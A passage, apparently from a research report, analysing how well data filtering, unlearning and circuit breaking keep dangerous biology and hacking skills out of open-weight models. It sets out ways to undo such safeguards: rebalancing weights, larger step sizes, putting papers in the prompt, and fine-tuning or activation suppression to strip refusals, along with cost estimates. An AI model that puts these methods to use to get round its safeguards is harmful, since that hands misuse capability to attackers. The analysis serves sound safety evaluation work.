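The two studies also tested different kinds of learning. O'Brien and colleagues trained models on scientific papers for up to 10,000 steps, while Rosati and colleagues trained them on the test questions for 293 steps. Those questions included ones that O'Brien and colleagues had dropped because they could be guessed from the answer options, so a model could raise its score without learning much biology. The new attack used plain gradient descent with a single step size. Much practical fine-tuning uses methods that adjust the step size for each weight, and rebalancing may affect those methods differently.

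Rosati and colleagues are more cautious in their closing discussion, where they write that filtering and unlearning may still slow an attack, but that missing information alone does not guarantee this. The experiment supports this narrower conclusion. Rebalancing raised the filtered model's held-out score by 8.7 points with no extra data or training, so the original figure of 10,000 steps applies to one attack on one arrangement of the weights.

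The effect was larger in an experiment on unlearning. Rosati and colleagues taught BERT-Tiny, a very small language model, to sort news articles into four topics, and then trained it to lose two of them. The edited model needed 280 training steps to recover, while a rebalanced copy needed only 25, with each using the best of three step sizes. This comparison rests on a single pair of runs, but an elevenfold reduction for almost no effort is a good reason to distrust any step count from one fixed set-up.

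An attacker can overcome some apparent resistance even more simply, by taking larger steps. In another of their experiments, shrinking one part of a network to 1.5 percent of its original scale raised the recovery time from one step to more than 500, but larger steps could cancel the effect exactly. Testers who search over step sizes, as Glarou and Jaggi did, are much less likely to mistake this kind of slowness for real protection.

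### When a capability counts as recovered

The largest document-filtered model in Glarou and Jaggi's study recovered the removed capability after only 100,000 tokens of further training. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* had not recovered after 305 million, about three thousand times as many. The models and subjects differed, but the main reason for the gap is probably that the two teams defined recovery differently.

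Glarou and Jaggi tested how well a model predicts PubMed text, and a model can pass that test largely by picking up the style of the articles. O'Brien and colleagues asked questions about the biology itself, which a model needs many separate facts to answer.

In another measurement by Glarou and Jaggi, a filtered model fully recovered its ability to predict medical text but did not recover at all on medical questions. Before the attack, the model, which had 521 million weights, had a loss on the questions 1.37 higher than the unfiltered model's. By the time it could predict PubMed text as well as the unfiltered model, the gap on the questions had grown to 1.54. The DETER model of the same size, which was also trained against medical text during pretraining, started with a gap of 5.33 on the questions. The gap was still 2.32 when it matched the unfiltered model on PubMed text.

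A recovery figure of 0.10 million tokens is therefore far too low an estimate of the training needed to restore medical knowledge. It is useful mainly for comparing methods within the same study.

Biological models raise the same difficulty. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) tests the effect of fine-tuning Evo 2, a genome model, on the kinds of virus its developers left out of its training data. It separately measures how well the model predicts viral sequences, the effects of mutations, and virulence. Some of these tests use the model's internal activations as well as its outputs. A model might regain one ability long before another, so a single estimate of how hard it is to recover "virology" could be badly misleading.

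### Whether larger models are harder to retrain

A frontier model can have a hundred times as many weights as the models in these experiments, so it is important to know how the amount of training needed to recover a removed capability changes with model size. Glarou and Jaggi provide some of the few direct measurements. The table shows how many million tokens of PubMed text each model needed to match the unfiltered model of the same size on their text measure.

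| Weights | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | Document filtering with DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

With document filtering, the number of tokens fell slightly as the models grew, from 0.13 to 0.10 million. That decline is smaller than a single attack step, which covered 40,960 tokens, so it is safest to conclude that size made little difference, even though larger models usually learn more from each example.

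With DETER, the number rose more than fivefold. Most of the increase came between 224 and 521 million weights. The largest model used a weaker suppression setting to keep its general performance comparable. The trend is encouraging, but four models are too few to show whether it would continue at a hundred times the size.

Rathi and Radford reported that filtering becomes more effective with scale, which seems to conflict with the first column of the table. But their slowdown measures how little a model knows at release. As models grow, the gap between the unfiltered model and the filtered one widens, so the slowdown rises even if the filtered model is no harder to retrain.

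Tokens also cost more to process in a larger model. A simple way to combine the two effects is a power law:

C = C₀ × (N/N₀)ᵏ

In the formula C = C₀(N/N₀)^k, C₀ is the computation needed to undo the safeguard in a model with N₀ weights, and C is the computation needed in a model with N weights. If recovery takes the same number of tokens at every size, computation grows in proportion to size and k is 1. The largest model in the table is 9.1 times the size of the smallest. Recovering the capability in the largest model took about 7 times as much computation with document filtering, so k is about 0.9, and about 49 times as much with DETER, so k is about 1.8.

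However, the computation needed to train from scratch grows even faster with model size. Glarou and Jaggi trained each model on about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for using computation efficiently. A model twice the size then trains on twice as many tokens, and each token takes twice as much computation, so k is 2 for training from scratch. The fine-tuning needed to undo DETER accordingly fell from about 0.017 percent of the pretraining tokens in the smallest model to 0.010 percent in the largest. The larger model therefore cost more dollars to attack, but less as a share of what it cost to build.

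### The price of three years

Suppose a developer wants a removal to hold for three years against an attacker with $10,000. If the cost of undoing it falls by a factor of g each year, the cost today has to be at least

$10,000 × g³.

This comes to about $740,000 with g = 4.2, the older estimate for hardware and training methods combined, and about $27,000 with g = 1.4, for hardware alone.

No one has measured to this standard the cost of undoing a removal in a model with 70 billion weights. Under the power law, going from 7 billion weights to 70 billion multiplies the cost by 10^k. To reach the target at 70 billion, k must therefore be at least the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of the target to the cost at 7 billion.

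| Cost to undo at 7 billion weights | k needed if costs fall 1.4 times a year | k needed if costs fall 4.2 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| $24 | 3.1 | 4.5 |
| $200 | 2.1 | 3.6 |
| $10,000 | 0.4 | 1.9 |

With either cost estimate for the nine-hour attack as the starting point, the required k is higher than any value Glarou and Jaggi measured. The true starting cost may be higher than $200, because that attack never restored the whole capability, or lower if a better attack exists. Even if it were $10,000, fifty times the larger estimate, the faster rate of decline would require a k of about 1.9.

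DETER's k of 1.8 comes close, but the cost of the attack starts very low. Running 2.09 million tokens through a model with 1.03 billion weights takes about 33 seconds on an H100 and costs less than three cents. If k stayed at 1.8 up to 70 billion weights, the attack would cost about $50. That figure is based on the lenient text measure. Restoring medical knowledge would cost more, but nobody has measured how much more at that size.

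The requirement looks somewhat easier to meet for very large models. At 700 billion weights, the size ratio is 100 and each required k halves. A safeguard that costs $200 to undo at 7 billion weights would then need a k of about 1.8 at the faster rate, which matches the trend for DETER. But this assumes that a trend from models of up to about one billion weights holds for a model nearly seven hundred times as large.

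The $740,000 target for the cost of undoing the safeguard is also high compared with the cost of training the model. At 80 tokens per weight, the ratio O'Brien and colleagues used, training a model with 70 billion weights from scratch would cost about $4.5 million in rented computing. The target is 16 percent of that, whereas the nine-hour attack cost about 0.055 percent as much as the original training. At 20 tokens per weight, training would cost about $1.1 million, and the target would be two thirds of that.

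### Whether fine-tuning gets cheaper at the same rate

The factor of 4.2 may be too high for an attack on an existing model. Cheaper chips help an attacker and a developer equally, but better training methods may help the attacker less. An attacker who fine-tunes an old model has to keep its design, and Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the past gains they measured to a change of design.

Better training text could still help attackers, and so could better optimisers, the procedures that turn gradients into changes to the weights. Glarou and Jaggi trained and attacked some models with AdamW, long the standard choice, and others with the newer Muon. The smallest filtered model needed 0.27 million tokens to recover with AdamW and 0.13 million with Muon. But these were separately pretrained models, so the comparison doesn't show that an attacker can speed up recovery by applying a new optimiser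 to an old model. Glarou and Jaggi found that attacks on their Muon models were slower with AdamW, and they cite other work in which using different optimisers for pretraining and fine-tuning made the fine-tuning less effective.

If methods improved the attack by only 1.57 times a year, the lowest estimate discussed earlier, the combined rate would be about 2.2 times a year. The three-year target would then fall to about $106,000, still more than five hundred times the larger cost estimate for the nine-hour attack.

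A steady yearly rate also leaves out sudden improvements in attacks. The rebalancing that cut BERT-Tiny's recovery from 280 steps to 25 equaled about seven years of hardware progress at 1.4 times a year. A developer can't predict when such discoveries will happen or recall released weights after one, so any measurement of recovery effort at release needs a wide margin.

A slow decline in the cost of fine-tuning helps only until training from scratch becomes cheaper. Suppose undoing a safeguard costs $740,000 today, and that cost falls only through hardware improvements, by a factor of 1.4 a year. If fine-tuning were the only route, the safeguard would hold off an attacker with $10,000 for almost 13 years. But if training an equivalent model from scratch costs $4.5 million today and that cost falls by a factor of 4.2 a year, the attacker could afford to do so in about 4.3 years.

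## Regaining a capability without retraining on the removed data

The recovery costs given so far are all for retraining. But someone who wants help with a dangerous task may not need to retrain the model, and making retraining more expensive doesn't prevent the alternatives. A model can use information that isn't in its weights, so the user can put a document in the prompt or let the model search for one. A capable model may also work out some of what is missing from what it still knows.

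### Putting the knowledge in the prompt

If a prompt describes an unfamiliar task or includes a few worked examples, a language model can often do the task straight away, with no change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, pointed out the problem it creates for capability removal. Suppose M is a model that knows a forbidden subject, M̂ is the same model after a perfect removal, and x is a question about the subject. An attacker who supplies the right background in the prompt gets

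M̂(prompt + x) ≈ M(x).

Given the background, the edited model answers about as well as the original did without it. Better unlearning can't prevent this, because at best it produces a model equivalent to one that never saw the material, and such a model can still use information it is given. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also have to filter what goes into a model and what comes out. This filtering works only if the developer hosts the model. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) likewise treats removing information from a model and suppressing its outputs as separate goals, and finds difficulties with both.

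O'Brien and colleagues tested whether their filtered models could answer biology questions when given the relevant information in the prompt. They took 1,000 abstracts from the biology papers they had used for their fine-tuning attacks and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write multiple-choice questions from them. They asked for questions that an expert could answer unaided and that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. Each model took the test once without the abstracts and once with the relevant abstract in the prompt. With the abstract, both the filtered models and the unfiltered model did well.

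Circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's activations when the forbidden subject comes up, partly closed this gap. Filtered models with circuit breaking tended to get the questions wrong even when the prompt contained the answer. The safeguards complemented each other in other tests too. Filtering alone held up less well than circuit breaking when the prompt contained 16 sample questions with answers, but better on average against an automated search for a prefix that draws out correct answers. Models with both safeguards withstood the sample questions.

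No model withstood fine-tuning combined with the abstracts. Filtering is harder to undo than circuit breaking, but an attacker who has the right document only needs to disable circuit breaking. O'Brien and colleagues had already seen circuit breaking fail after fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text. The combination is therefore only about as durable against this attack as circuit breaking alone. According to Casper and colleagues, nobody has yet developed a tamper-resistant safeguard against it.

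The computing cost of reading is negligible. Training on a token takes about three times as much computation as reading it, so the computation used in the nine-hour, $24 attack would let the same model read about 915 million tokens, or roughly 90,000 papers of 10,000 tokens each. The attacker has to pay for the reading again with each new question, but reading one paper costs well under a tenth of a cent. At that price, this route hardly depends on chips getting cheaper.

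However, this was about the easiest kind of open-book test. The researchers had already found the right document, and the questions were meant to be trivial for a layperson who had it. The test shows that a filtered model can understand a biology abstract. Planning a long project from many papers is much harder, and these small models, which had no training as assistants, were too weak to show whether a filtered model could do it.

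The same weakness can be useful to a company that keeps its model closed. O'Brien and colleagues note that a filtered model could still work with sensitive material it is given, so the company could provide that material only to scientists it trusts.

### Working out what the data left out

A model may not need a removed document if it can rebuild the contents from related knowledge. Shumailov and colleagues give an example with animals. Suppose a model understands "ear", "eye", "tail", "big", "striped" and "gallops", and defines a cat as something with an ear, an eye and a tail. A tiger is then a big, striped cat, and a zebra is something big and striped that gallops. A developer who wants the model never to discuss tigers can delete the concept of a tiger, but a user can restore it by describing a big, striped cat. Deleting "striped" would prevent that, but the model would then no longer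 understand zebras.

In this example the user supplies the definition, but models can also make such connections themselves during training. For *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on distances and directions between known cities and places with meaningless names, such as "City 50337". All the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres away, so identifying City 50337 as Paris required combining several statements. Afterwards, the model could often name the city, its country and a food people eat there, with none of those statements in the prompt. In other experiments, models estimated a coin's bias after training on individual flips, or wrote out a mathematical function after training only on its inputs and outputs.

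The ability was unreliable, and the models never learned some of the functions. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where the researchers compared them. Later work found related effects. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes how models fine-tuned to choose the risky option could then report that they were risky without being told so. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that models use facts from earlier training to make inferences about new data.

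The task in these experiments was much easier than rebuilding filtered biology knowledge. GPT-3.5 had already learned a great deal about Paris and only had to match a new label to it, whereas a filtered model has not learned the missing fact. The researchers also provided 5,045 training examples for each unknown city, which is far more concentrated evidence than a filter is likely to leave.

Some facts can't be deduced. Many findings in biology are results of experiments that could have turned out differently, so a model can't recover them by reasoning alone. It could more plausibly deduce a procedure made up of standard steps. *Connecting the Dots* gives descriptions of ordinary laboratory protocols as an example of text that might contain implicit evidence about a hazardous fact.

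A model with a much larger gap in its knowledge provides a more natural test. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a model with 13 billion weights, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. It should know nothing of digital computers, so they tested whether models trained on such text could learn to program in Python from a few examples in the prompt. Even with 100 attempts at each problem, these models did far worse than models of the same design trained on the modern web. Every correct program was either a simple one-liner or a small change to one of the examples. In one case, the prompt included a function that encodes text by shifting each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

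Performance improved slowly but steadily with scale. This is weak evidence for or against filtering. The model is small by current standards, so it is a poor guide to what a frontier model could rebuild. It also saw none of the material related to programming in modern text, whereas a model filtered for dangerous biology still learns the neighbouring biology and chemistry that would help it most.

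### Whether stronger models weaken the filter

Rathi and Radford found that filtering works better in larger models, but they warn that this trend could reverse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few samples the filter misses, or from a few examples that a search tool adds to its prompt.

A filter will almost certainly miss some samples. Levine and colleagues filtered out text written after 1930, a much clearer boundary than "dangerous biology", but their model still learned some details of the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations. A small model may learn almost nothing from such leaks, while a larger one may learn a fact from only a few occurrences.

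Rathi and Radford argue that filtering would still be useful if the trend reversed. A model that lacks the knowledge has to reason at length about the subject before it can answer, which gives a monitor much more text in which to spot misuse. But this only helps a company that can see the reasoning. When attackers run the model on their own computers, nobody else reads the extra reasoning, and it takes them a little more time and money.

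As models get better at reasoning, filtering will probably become less effective, but not equally for all information. A model should recover removed information most easily when it follows from things the model already knows, and least easily when someone had to discover it in a laboratory. An attacker still needs a source for laboratory findings, though a stronger model will also be better at finding and using one.

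### Rare knowledge and general skill

Much of dangerous biology depends on rare knowledge, so a model trained without the relevant documents can still do nearly everything its users want.

Much of hacking relies on general programming skill. Finding a flaw in a program, like fixing an ordinary bug, involves reading the code closely, working out how it handles input that its author didn't expect, and noticing where this differs from what the author intended. Specialist knowledge helps, but a model that was good at programming would have most of the underlying ability even if it were trained without any text on hacking. To remove that ability, a developer would have to remove programming skill itself, like deleting "striped" in the animal example, and almost everything the model is for depends on that skill. Similarly, Proud and Fram's models may have regained their Perl ability so quickly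 because they could still write Python and Bash.

Computers also give fast feedback. A model that lacks a fact about a piece of software can make up for it by trial and error, reading the error message and trying again within seconds. In biology, an experiment may take days and requires a laboratory.

Removing enough general skill to limit a model's offensive hacking would also make it worse at writing and defending software, since repairing security flaws requires finding them first. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether filtering can limit offensive hacking when it is so closely tied to defensive work.

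Lee, Han and Yun (2026) note in *Mark, Don't Erase* that, even in a scientific field, hazardous knowledge shares its vocabulary, concepts and causal structure with the harmless expertise around it, so unlearning and refusal training tend to suppress both. They propose leaving the knowledge in the model and marking hazardous sentences with a special token during further pretraining. They then train the model to give hazardous answers only when the token is present and to refuse otherwise. In models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights, accuracy on hazardous questions stayed near 18 percent without the token, and the models kept 93 percent of the ordinary assistant's score on a broad knowledge test.

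Lee and colleagues also found that refusal was more selective in models with more knowledge of the hazardous subject. This fits Rathi and Radford's finding that their filtered models were poor at distinguishing one branch of medicine from another. This selectivity is a good reason to keep the knowledge in a hosted model and control its use. Open-weight developers face a difficult choice, because an attacker can unlock the same knowledge that makes refusals precise.

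Biology and hacking both require knowledge and skill. Planning an experiment and working out why it failed take judgement as well as facts, while some attacks depend on obscure details of a particular system. Filters for both subjects are built around knowledge. Rathi and Radford point out that their classifier removes text related to a subject, while the ideal filter would remove whatever text most improves the capability. These may differ, so a filter could miss text that teaches a useful way of reasoning. Most existing tests also focus on knowledge, so a good result on them is weaker evidence about skills.

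### When an AI does the engineering

Retraining a model has also required people who know how to do it. AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision, could do some of that skilled work for an attacker who pays for the computing time.

Kyle O'Brien, who co-led *Deep Ignorance*, trains models from scratch and already knew how to code. In late 2026, O'Brien wrote of getting "tremendous uplift" from a group of Claude agents that automate experiments around the clock. The safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable model flagged some of O'Brien's requests to optimise the underlying infrastructure, but did not interfere with setting up and monitoring training runs. This is one expert's experience with legitimate research, so we can't infer from it how much an agent would help a novice.

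A company that hosts an agent could refuse fine-tuning requests when the training material is obviously dangerous. Refusing all fine-tuning would be much harder, because thousands of businesses do it for harmless reasons. If the agent runs on open weights, there is no such company to refuse the request.

AI agents can lower the total cost of an attack even if the computing cost stays the same. When the computing costs only tens of dollars, most of the expense can easily be the engineer's time, which an agent reduces. The agent can work through failed runs and search for good settings. More people could then carry out attacks for which computing cost was never the main obstacle. A protected model's harmless outputs can also help train another model, so a safeguard on the first doesn't completely prevent it from contributing to the second.

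### O'Brien's reassessment

O'Brien and colleagues argued in a footnote to the first version of *Deep Ignorance*, published in August 2025, that a model which could find dangerous information on the web would give an attacker little extra help, because the attacker could use the same search tool directly.

In late 2026, O'Brien described this as a failure to look ahead. The argument made sense for the chatbots of mid-2025, which mostly found and explained information. Someone who can find and read a paper loses little without a chatbot to summarise it. But an agent can act on the paper, by writing and running the code or working through a long plan, and a person can't do that just because they have the same search engine. O'Brien's own experience of coding with agents was a counterexample to the argument.

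O'Brien wrote that the paper had painted "a too rosy picture" of filtering. In O'Brien's view, it should have put more weight on the conclusion that filtering prevents learning but is not enough for open-weight models, since attackers can fine-tune them or supply the knowledge in the prompt. O'Brien expects aggressive filtering to work for a time and then fail as models improve. A lasting solution would have to stop a model from learning the dangerous subject later and from reasoning about it in context, which O'Brien thinks needs new science rather than more of the existing techniques.

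O'Brien also worried that companies treat filtering as a robust solution. When some readers doubted that any important developer does, O'Brien pointed to Moonshot, a Chinese company that had said it filtered a new model's training data to limit the model's hacking ability.

The best reply to O'Brien's pessimism is that an attacker still needs the right documents. The open-book test gave each model the abstract that contained the answer. A real attacker has to know what to look for, tell a sound paper from a misleading one, and notice when something important is missing. Casper and colleagues observe that human experts search the web for answers in their field better than non-experts do, and they find it intuitive that the same holds for models. If so, a filtered model would be a worse research assistant than an unfiltered one, even with full internet access. But as far as they know, nobody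 has tested this directly in large models.

Having to obtain documents is still a weaker barrier here than it is to retraining, because a user who needs one fact may need only one paper. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on more than 24,000 documents.

Reading about a subject also doesn't make someone an expert in it. An expert draws on thousands of connected facts without looking each one up, and often notices a mistake because something seems odd. Shilov and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning a model on a subject may work less well than including it in pretraining. Putting the material in the prompt can work even less well. In *Connecting the Dots*, GPT-3.5 learned less from up to 200 examples in its prompt than from fine-tuning on thousands. That comparison used an old model and didn't allow it to reason step by step, so it probably understates what current models can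 do with a prompt.

These replies are strongest for biology and for attackers who are not experts. A specialist can choose the papers and check the answers, and may want a model mainly for the work in between, which filtering does little to prevent. For hacking, much of the needed skill was never in the removed documents. Casper and colleagues call for comparing a model that lacks the removed knowledge with one that has it, on complex, realistic tasks and with both allowed to search. This comparison would settle how much filtering still helps, but it would need to be repeated regularly because a released model's weights stay the same while the search tools and agents around it keep improving.

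## What developers have done when releasing weights

Developers who publish weights have mostly argued that their models are too weak to add much danger, or no more capable than what people can already get. They have relied less on removing dangerous capabilities. Of the main releases between August 2025 and October 2026, only Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro came with scores for the same model with and without capability removal, which lowered its score by about a tenth.

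### OpenAI attacks its own model

Developers used to judge an open release mainly by how often the finished model refused harmful requests. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI pointed out that this tests the model before a determined attacker has changed it. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, the team fine-tuned it to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity.

OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build an equivalent model from scratch. Most research on tamper resistance assumes an attacker with far fewer resources. The researchers also used OpenAI's own methods for reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful answers), which few outsiders could match.

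The first stage cut the model's refusal rate to nearly zero without lowering its scores on general tests. The researchers then trained one version for biology, with a web browser and a mix of public and in-house question sets. They trained another for hacking, on 264 puzzles from security competitions.

They compared the results with o3's, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" capability level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. For the biology tests, they used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse.

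The biology version of gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on a test of unwritten laboratory knowledge but did worse than o3 on OpenAI's other tests. On four tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, the two models scored about the same overall. Fine-tuning raised many of the biology scores substantially, partly because the model had stopped refusing to answer. The fine-tuned model still did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

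Training the model for hacking improved its performance very little. Its score on professional-level puzzles rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. On simulated networks, every model scored zero unless the researchers gave it hints. Most failures came from wasting time on slow commands, misusing tools or giving up on promising approaches too early, not from a lack of security knowledge.

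Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with open-weight models that an attacker could already download. On most of the biology tests, at least one of these models performed at or near the level of the unmodified gpt-oss. The researchers did not fine-tune the existing models, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much the release added. They concluded that the release might add a little to biological risk without significantly advancing what was possible, and this conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

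This is the closest any of these developers has come to measuring successful removal as defined at the start, by the highest score an attacker can reach within a budget. But one attack, however expensive, gives only a lower bound on that score. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and their tools basic. They also never tried training on the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the pretraining data, which is the obvious way to test whether the filter mattered.

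OpenAI's case for release therefore rested on the model's limited ability, and it would have been much the same without any filtering. That argument stops working once models improve. OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent, a closed product released in July 2025, as High in biology, and Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach that level. They also warned against judging each release only by what it adds to existing open models, because many small increases could add up to a level of capability that nobody would have accepted in a single release.

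### Kimi K3

A year later, an open-weight model could complete a simulated network attack on its own. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, launched Kimi K3 on its own service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. In between, the UK's AISI and the US government's CAISI jointly tested the model's hacking ability, and CAISI (2026) published the findings on 23 July.

ExploitBench tests models on 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. A model earns credit for each stage it reaches, from triggering a flaw to running arbitrary code on the target. K3 scored 32 percent, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at hacking the month before. The leading US models averaged 76.2 percent, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). K3 never reached the final stage,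 which the US models reached for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

The agencies also tested K3 on the simulated 32-step attack on a company network that AISI had used to test GLM-5.2. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest US models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. CAISI took this to mean that K3 can attack small, poorly defended networks by itself once someone has given it access. The simulated network had no defenders, and the test did not penalize the model for setting off alarms.

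K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this, so an attacker would have had little refusal training to remove. But the agencies reported results only for K3 as Moonshot served it. OpenAI had asked what its model could do after further training, and Moonshot itself answered that question for K3 three months later.

### The cyber data left out of K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model, released in late October 2026, as "a post-trained version of Kimi K3", with much more computation spent on post-training. As post-training increased, the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general text used for mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training, and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning.

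Moonshot removed the security material from both stages and kept the general coding tasks. It compared the released model with a version trained with that material, using an unpublished in-house test of recently disclosed flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel. In the test, the model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run code the model chooses. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives Moonshot's scores for K3 and a competing open model.

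| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |

The 9.5-point difference may be less reliable than it looks. All four scores are exactly what a test of 21 tasks would produce, with 7, 17, 18 and 19 solved. If the test was that small, the model with the capability removed solved only two fewer tasks, a difference that chance alone could easily explain. The number of tasks could also be a larger multiple of 21, which would make the result somewhat more reliable.

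Even at face value, the removal did little to hold the model back. The score rose by 47.7 points from K3, compared with the 57.2 it would have risen without the removal. General training in coding and long tasks must have produced most of the improvement, as one would expect if hacking depends mainly on programming skill. An attacker could also let the model make more attempts. If all tasks were equally hard and every attempt independent, the released model would need between four and five attempts to match what the version without the removal did in three. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so some might take the released model many more attempts.

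The figures also show that a test of unmodified weights may reveal little about what the model can do after further training. Within three months, further training had raised K3's score on this test from 33.3 percent to between 81 and 90.5 percent. Few attackers could afford training on Moonshot's scale, but a large company or a government could.

Moonshot said it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", AsiaOne reported in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). According to Maier, the company says closed models released at least three months ago are still better at hacking than K3.1 Pro. It also argues that open weights help defenders, such as organisations whose old software few people check for flaws.

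The argument about defenders is reasonable, and publishing the comparison was unusually open. But the standard is weaker than it sounds, because an open-weight model slightly behind the closed ones can still be the most capable one available without a company's filters and monitoring.

Moonshot published the weights roughly on schedule. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported their release on 5 November, and Moonshot AI's download page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists 2.8 trillion weights.

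The first independent test suggests that the removal left a very capable model. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, compares the model with an Anthropic model from June on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. The two did about equally well, and K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to reach that level. Neither completed AISI's hardest network. K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, so AISI did not have to modify it or trick it into helping. Each successful attack cost about $42, according to Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026).

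AISI concludes that open models still trail closed ones by roughly as long as before, so Moonshot kept to its aim of not advancing the absolute frontier. But although Anthropic restricts access to Mythos 5, anyone with enough hardware can now run a model that matched it on these networks.

### A base that was already public

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether fine-tuning would restore the missing 9.5 points. There is good reason to expect it could, because K3.1 Pro is built on weights that Moonshot had already released.

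Moonshot built K3.1 Pro from K3, a finished model, and filtered only the data it added, whereas O'Brien and colleagues filtered their data before pretraining began. Filtering at this stage can only limit what the model learns after K3. Any security knowledge K3 acquired is already public, and most of it has probably survived in K3.1 Pro.

The filter kept out practice on security tasks, which outsiders can supply much more easily than they can repeat a pretraining run. If they started from K3, they would have to reproduce Moonshot's large programme of general training as well as the security tasks. Starting from K3.1 Pro is likely to be far cheaper, because it lacks only the security training. K3 still matters for a developer with its own methods and a large budget, since Moonshot can't limit what others build on K3 by leaving something out of a later model.

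K3.1 Pro's size is an obstacle to restoring the lost skill. Wen Zhou (2026) reported in the Chinese outlet ITHome that the weights take up about 5.6 terabytes at ordinary precision and at least 1.4 terabytes when compressed, which is too much for a single consumer graphics card. The computation might not cost much. The model uses about 104 billion of its weights on each token, roughly 15 times as many as the models in *Deep Ignorance* have in total. Training it on the 305 million tokens used in the nine-hour, $24 attack would therefore cost about $360 if the chips ran as efficiently. They would probably run less efficiently, because a model this large has to be spread over many chips. Reinforcement learning would cost more, since the model has to generate its own attempts. The main unknown is how much training it would take to restore the skill, and OpenAI's method of attacking its own model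 would be a good way to find out.

An attacker may not need to restore what Moonshot removed from K3.1 Pro, because by Moonshot's own figures another open model, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, solved more of the test than the released K3.1 Pro did. In the terms used earlier, A, the cost of adapting some other available model, was already close to zero for anyone who wanted a score of 85.7 percent. Removal might have achieved more if DeepSeek had also removed these capabilities from its model, but no company can arrange that alone.

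### Muse Spark Open

Meta published the 816 billion weights of Muse Spark Open on 15 October 2026. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (Meta, 2026) says that the company gave the model additional safety post-training because of the risks of open weights. It also says that Meta evaluated the model for the most severe risks under its own safety framework, and that the model met the thresholds for release. Meta put detailed results in the model card and promised a full evaluation report later.

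In the announcement, Meta doesn't mention removing any capability or keeping a stronger model closed. It also doesn't say whether it tried to undo the safeguards before release, as OpenAI had. That test matters because extra safety training usually means more training to refuse, which attackers have repeatedly removed for very little money. If Meta's thresholds apply to the model with its safeguards intact, meeting them is little evidence of what the model will do for someone who modifies it. The case for release is much stronger if the thresholds apply to a version without safeguards.

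Muse Spark Open is also easier to run than K3.1 Pro. Two Mac Studio desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each can hold the entire model, but not even the compressed version of K3.1 Pro. The hardware barrier that Tse and colleagues described is therefore much lower for running this model, though fine-tuning it takes considerably more memory.

### How much the safeguards were hiding

Comparing a model before and after someone strips its safeguards shows how much those safeguards were holding back. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, call the difference the safety gap. They estimate a model's effective dangerous capability as

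E = a × r,

where a is its accuracy on a proxy benchmark such as WMDP-Bio, and r is the share of dangerous requests it complies with. The safety gap is E after the removal of the safeguards minus E before.

Researchers tested Meta's Llama 3 models, which ranged from 1 billion to 405 billion weights. As released, most of the models complied with fewer than 5 percent of requests about biological weapons. After the researchers fine-tuned them on 51 harmful examples, or suppressed the activation pattern that controls refusal, the models complied with up to 95 percent. Their accuracy hardly changed, which indicates that refusal training had made them less likely to comply without reducing their ability to answer correctly.

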